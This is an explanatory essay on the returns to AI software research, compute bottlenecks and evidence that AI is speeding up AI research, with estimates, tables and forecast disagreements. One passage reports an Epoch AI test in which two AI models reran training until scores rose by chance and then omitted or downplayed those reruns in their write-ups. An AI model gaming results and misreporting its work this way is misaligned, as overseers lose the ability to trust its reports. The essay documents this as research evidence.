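Software here means an AI system's design, training method, data and everything else except the hardware. Its efficiency doubles when the same computing power does twice as much useful AI work. If doubling research input eventually makes software 2^r times as efficient, r is the return to software research. An r of 2 means doubling the input quadruples efficiency, while an r of 0.5 means doubling it raises efficiency by 41%.

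In the growth equation, r is λ/β, the one ratio that can be estimated from the historical record. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.1 with λ set to 1, so r is about 0.3.

The value matters most once AI does all the research, because more efficient software then lets the same chips run more researchers. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Each time software efficiency doubles, so does the number of researchers. The table shows the first three doublings in two cases.

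| | Papers needed per doubling | Researchers | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows down | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress speeds up | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, which outpaces the growth in researchers. In the second, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many. If that continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so growth would have to reach some physical limit before then.

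An r of 1 separates a slowdown from an acceleration. In the long run, the two cases correspond to an r of about 0.6 and 1.7. Adding a parallelization penalty would make the slowdown and the acceleration more gradual without changing that threshold, although a ceiling on parallel work could still stop an acceleration.

An r below 1 can still bring a lot of progress. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in under a year. With an r of 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

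Forethought cites Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Ho and Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, get a central estimate above 1 for language models too, but it is so uncertain that the true value could easily be above or below 1.

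They also explain why the data are poor. One measure of research input counts papers about language, but language models also use ideas from other fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, includes "residual connections", which owe a lot to work on images. Another counts OpenAI's staff and computing but leaves out the academic research the company learns from. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI, total input grew more slowly than this measure, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

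### Davidson's conversion of ability into copies

Forethought's toy model increases the number of AI researchers but keeps their ability fixed. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page, would arguably change little. They say there is very little data on how many extra researchers would match a given gain in ability.

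Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimates this by starting with a small difference. Suppose that making every researcher one standard deviation more productive would speed up progress 1.5 times, and that tripling the number of researchers would do the same. Then one standard deviation of ability counts as a tripling of numbers. Davidson assumes that every further standard deviation is worth as much as the first, which gives:

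| Gain in ability, in standard deviations | Speed-up | Counts as this many times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 |
| 2 | 2.3 times | 9 |
| 4 | 5.1 times | 81 |
| 6 | 11.4 times | 729 |

The 1.5 and the 3 are only illustrations. In the forecasting model, Davidson's central values imply that ten times as much effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) produces AI researchers who make progress four times as fast.

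Davidson checked the forecast by combining a survey with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt. The survey, done for the AI 2027 scenario, asked researchers at AI companies how much faster work would go if top experts replaced typical researchers. Greenblatt estimated how much additional effective compute a model needs to go from the level of a weaker expert to that of a better one. Combining the two gave a speed-up of only 2.2 times, and Davidson concluded that the forecast might give too much weight to ability.

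This difference is large enough to change whether a company should double its training compute or its number of copies. If ten times the effective training compute gives a fourfold gain, doubling it gives about 1.5 times the progress. If the gain is 2.2-fold, doubling gives about 1.27 times. Doubling the number of copies gives about 1.29 times in the illustration above, so doubling training compute is better under the first estimate and slightly worse under the second. Davidson finds the second estimate implausible, but both rest on people's opinions about situations that nobody has observed.

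One critic objected that the conversion may be misconceived, because a very able researcher might do things in a month that no number of ordinary researchers could. For example, a person who had read and understood the entire internet might easily find many ideas that everyone else had missed, so the record of how hard ideas were for ordinary researchers would be a poor guide.

Davidson agrees that most of the progress would probably come from greater ability, and that 729 ordinary researchers might never match one genius. But the calculation only requires that the first standard deviation be worth 1.5 times the progress and that each later one be worth the same, so it doesn't depend on such a match. The forecasting model then treats the result as extra copies and assumes they always keep helping, which is also unrealistic. Davidson hopes the two errors roughly cancel.

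This is a good answer to the claim that the method is meaningless, but the estimate then depends on later gains increasing progress by the same factor as the first. If each standard deviation multiplied progress by 1.3, six of them would give a speed-up of 4.8 instead of 11.4, and if each multiplied it by 1.7, the speed-up would be 24.

Davidson accepts that the return to intelligence might be higher beyond the human range and suggests looking for signs of this among the very best people, for example by comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best. The olympiad records are weak evidence of a rising return, since gold medalists were much further ahead in Fields Medals than in papers.

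### Research taste as a separate quantity

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, avoids part of this problem by modeling research taste separately. In its model, programming work and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much the company learns from each one. Progress depends on the number of experiments multiplied by the amount learned from each.

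Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month, and two of those experiments lead to an improvement. Hiring ten times as many programmers won't help if the chips are already busy. But if researchers chose experiments well enough that four of the 100 succeeded, the rate of progress would double without any new chips.

The model can therefore represent a company whose AI writes all the code while people still choose the experiments. Adding more copies of that AI soon stops helping, but an AI with better taste still helps. This describes research more accurately than a single count of researchers does, but it adds another number that is hard to measure, because a company rarely learns what would have happened if it had run the experiments it rejected.

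### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

In November 2026, Patel argued that AI research is much like the part of mathematics that AI already excels at. Mathematicians value new theories more than answers to obscure questions, but AI companies want methods that work and care little about theory. Working through a long list of modest, well-defined problems could therefore be extremely valuable to them.

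Patel's main example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks it could have been invented two years earlier. Several groups already knew that "attention", a way for a model to look back at any part of a text, helped it use information from far away. If Douglas is right, the field lacked somebody willing to try many combinations of known ideas, as with the unit distance conjecture. But his argument relies on hindsight, which may make the transformer look easier to find than it was.

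The first objection is that somebody has to choose what to measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the critic Cindy Wu argues that the hard part of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game, and creating the data to go with them. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Real improvements in AI also tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, for example, but it also works for images.

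Patel's point about general improvements is convincing, but predicting text is only part of what developers want from a model. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, doesn't depend on the second stage of training. During that stage, models learn to solve science problems, write code and be honest, so a company that optimized only the loss would leave much of the work undone.

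Wu's point about data is harder to judge. In a study Patel paid for, Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the data improvements came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text. AI researchers can do this work without expertise in other subjects, and AI could plausibly take it over. But the study covers only public data for the first stage of training. Companies also need data for teaching difficult professional skills, which may require experts in those professions.

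### Noisy experiments and a test of complete projects

AI research also lacks anything as reliable as Lean. A proof either passes the checker or fails, but two training runs with the same method can get different scores by chance. Picking the best of many runs can therefore make a useless method look good. If its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points.

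This happened in a test by Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026). Two AI models tried to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a method people had recently published that teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access, and had to do everything from having the idea to analyzing the results.

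GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In a shorter account, also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) say that a generous reading would give Sol 35%, but that its method also made training much slower and seems to have copied techniques Sol already knew. They don't count Fable's result as an improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Their written reasoning shows they recognized that this would inflate the scores. Fable described some of the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It barely mentioned them in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company running a thousand such agents would need many people to check the results, or a separate test that didn't let the agents keep retrying until they scored well by chance.

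Newer models also fell short, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly recreating the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. So even models that had the right idea had trouble carrying it out.

The test is good evidence against the claim that these models could already do independent AI research as well as people. But it used only one research problem and gave each of the two models a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The Navier–Stokes run cost millions of dollars and used a stronger model. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models did a year earlier.

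### When computing power limits research

Experiments on large models are expensive, so a million more AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for chips. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If K is the computing power for experiments and L is the amount of research labor, human or AI, a common assumption is

> research input = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

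The exponents come from how companies divide their research budgets. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds goes to computing power and one-third to people. In a competitive market, those shares should match how much each contributes to research, though the market for AI chips is hardly competitive.

The table compares this formula with two alternatives that start from the same shares. All three keep computing power fixed.

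| How well labor replaces computing power | Research input with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (the two simply add up) | 4 times | 334 times |
| Partly (the formula above) | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| Poorly (a harmonic mean, as in the model of research tasks) | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |

Even the middle case makes accelerating progress much less likely. If better software increases only the number of AI researchers, labor's exponent of 1/3 reduces the effective r to a third of its original value. The estimate for image recognition falls from 1.4 to 0.47, well below the dividing line of 1. Progress would speed up only if the original r were above 3.

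Ho and Whitfill also give figures for calculating r directly. In the years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, so by this formula research input grew about 3.2-fold. They estimate that software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes r about 0.96, or 0.32 after the adjustment for fixed computing power. If efficiency instead grew fourfold a year, r would be 1.2 before the adjustment and 0.4 after it.

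A researcher who learns twice as much from each experiment has, in effect, twice the computing power, which raises research input by 59%. The formula, like the standard growth equation, instead treats a better researcher as more labor, and doubling labor raises the input by only 26%. If chips are the scarce input, research taste is worth considerably more than extra copies. This gives a company a strong reason to train a more capable model even if it can run fewer copies.

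Forethought argues that better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company can learn what it needs from small training runs, doubling efficiency lets it run twice as many. But if experiments have to be almost as large as the company's best model, which grows every year, this advantage may disappear.

The available data can't settle which of these is right. Ho and Whitfill cite a study by Whitfill and Wu that got opposite results depending on how it measured computing power. Research labor appeared to substitute well for raw computing power but very poorly for experiments near the size of the best models. The second result seems more realistic if new methods often behave differently at large scale, but the data came from only four companies.

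Some methods help mainly in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a design that saves 10% of the work in small runs but three-quarters of it in runs 100,000 times larger. Such a method becomes more valuable every year to a company that keeps buying chips. That looks like progress in software, but it would stop if the number of chips stayed fixed. Davidson agrees that this weakens the case for an acceleration but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would confirm this.

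### Whether AI research is already speeding up

AI already does a substantial share of the work at the leading companies. According to Patel, Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If Claude finished that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would require AI to help with the work that people still lead.

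The best outside evidence on the total effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. The table gives the figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

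| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

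Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Expert expectations had also differed widely. Greenblatt, whose estimate Davidson used, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Reinforcement learning might instead explain the faster pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. AI agents weren't yet good enough to be the cause. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only once, in late 2025, so the company might have begun to benefit from the same technique later.

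This fits the public scores well. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% refers to the present pace and rests partly on evidence that isn't public.

Even if METR is right, the doubling doesn't show whether attention or capability mattered more, because researchers were using far more agents and better ones at the same time. Patel reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers spent about $1,000 a day on internal coding agents at the beginning of summer 2026 and more than $7,000 a day by the end. The agents also improved during those months.

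OpenAI's pretraining loss shows an even sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 of the company's models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Since February 2026, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each reduction in loss usually takes a larger increase in computing power than the last. But the loss data alone don't show how much of the improvement came from computing power and how much from better methods or data.

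Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had typically guessed higher. If they also overestimated how fast training compute was growing, they underestimated how fast software efficiency was growing, and r may be higher than they estimated.

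Yet Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company may need to run many experiments to find a method that lets the final training run use little computing power. Both fit the formula above, in which research depends heavily on computing power even when most of the gains come from better ideas.

### How far the forecasts differ

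Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A one-time doubling of speed would not be enough for that, and the estimates of r do not settle whether the acceleration compounds.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation and a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%, and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

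They disagree mainly about whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this acceleration would continue through many tenfold improvements before slowing down. Erdil knows the data well, having coauthored the paper whose statistical method Ho and Whitfill used to estimate r.

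Even Erdil forecasts rapid change, expecting that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Experiments that could separate attention from capability

Companies could learn much more by varying the number of agents and the quality of the model separately. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period. One candidate problem is making NanoGPT, a small language model with public code, train more efficiently. Researchers could see when additional agents start repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point.

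The experiment has to separate crowding from difficulty. A larger group will find the easy improvements sooner and spend the rest of the week on harder ones, so its total gain will understate how much the extra agents helped. One solution is to record how long each group takes to reach the same milestone, such as cutting training time by 5%. If one agent takes 40 hours, ten agents take 10 and a hundred take 8, then λ is about 0.6 for the first tenfold increase and 0.1 for the second.

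Researchers could then repeat the experiment with a more capable model, giving every group the same computing power for its training runs. If ten agents on the old model always matched one on the new model, attention could replace capability at a fixed rate over that range. If even a thousand old agents never reached what one new agent did in the same time, the rate would be useless for that problem. Davidson's conversion relies on small gains in ability, so a series of slightly better models would test it more directly than one much better model.

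Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly giving researchers different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. This would show how well good ideas can replace experiments. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from better data. Han's study gives a first answer to the question about data.

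The results so far cover only parts of this plan. OpenAI tested different numbers of agents, up to 16, and Epoch AI tested different models with the same computing budget. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies both the number of agents and the model over a wide range on one AI research problem.

Such an experiment would also have to control for memory. People have published many ways to speed up NanoGPT, and a newer model's training data may include more of them, so it could do better without being more capable. The newer models in Epoch AI's test had this advantage. Using an unpublished training problem would avoid it.

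NanoGPT may also make extra agents look more useful than they would be at an AI company. It trains quickly on a few chips, so a thousand agents could each test their own ideas. They couldn't all do that with a model that takes weeks to train on most of a company's chips. Only a few companies have enough computing power to repeat the experiment at that scale, and they would have to delay other work.
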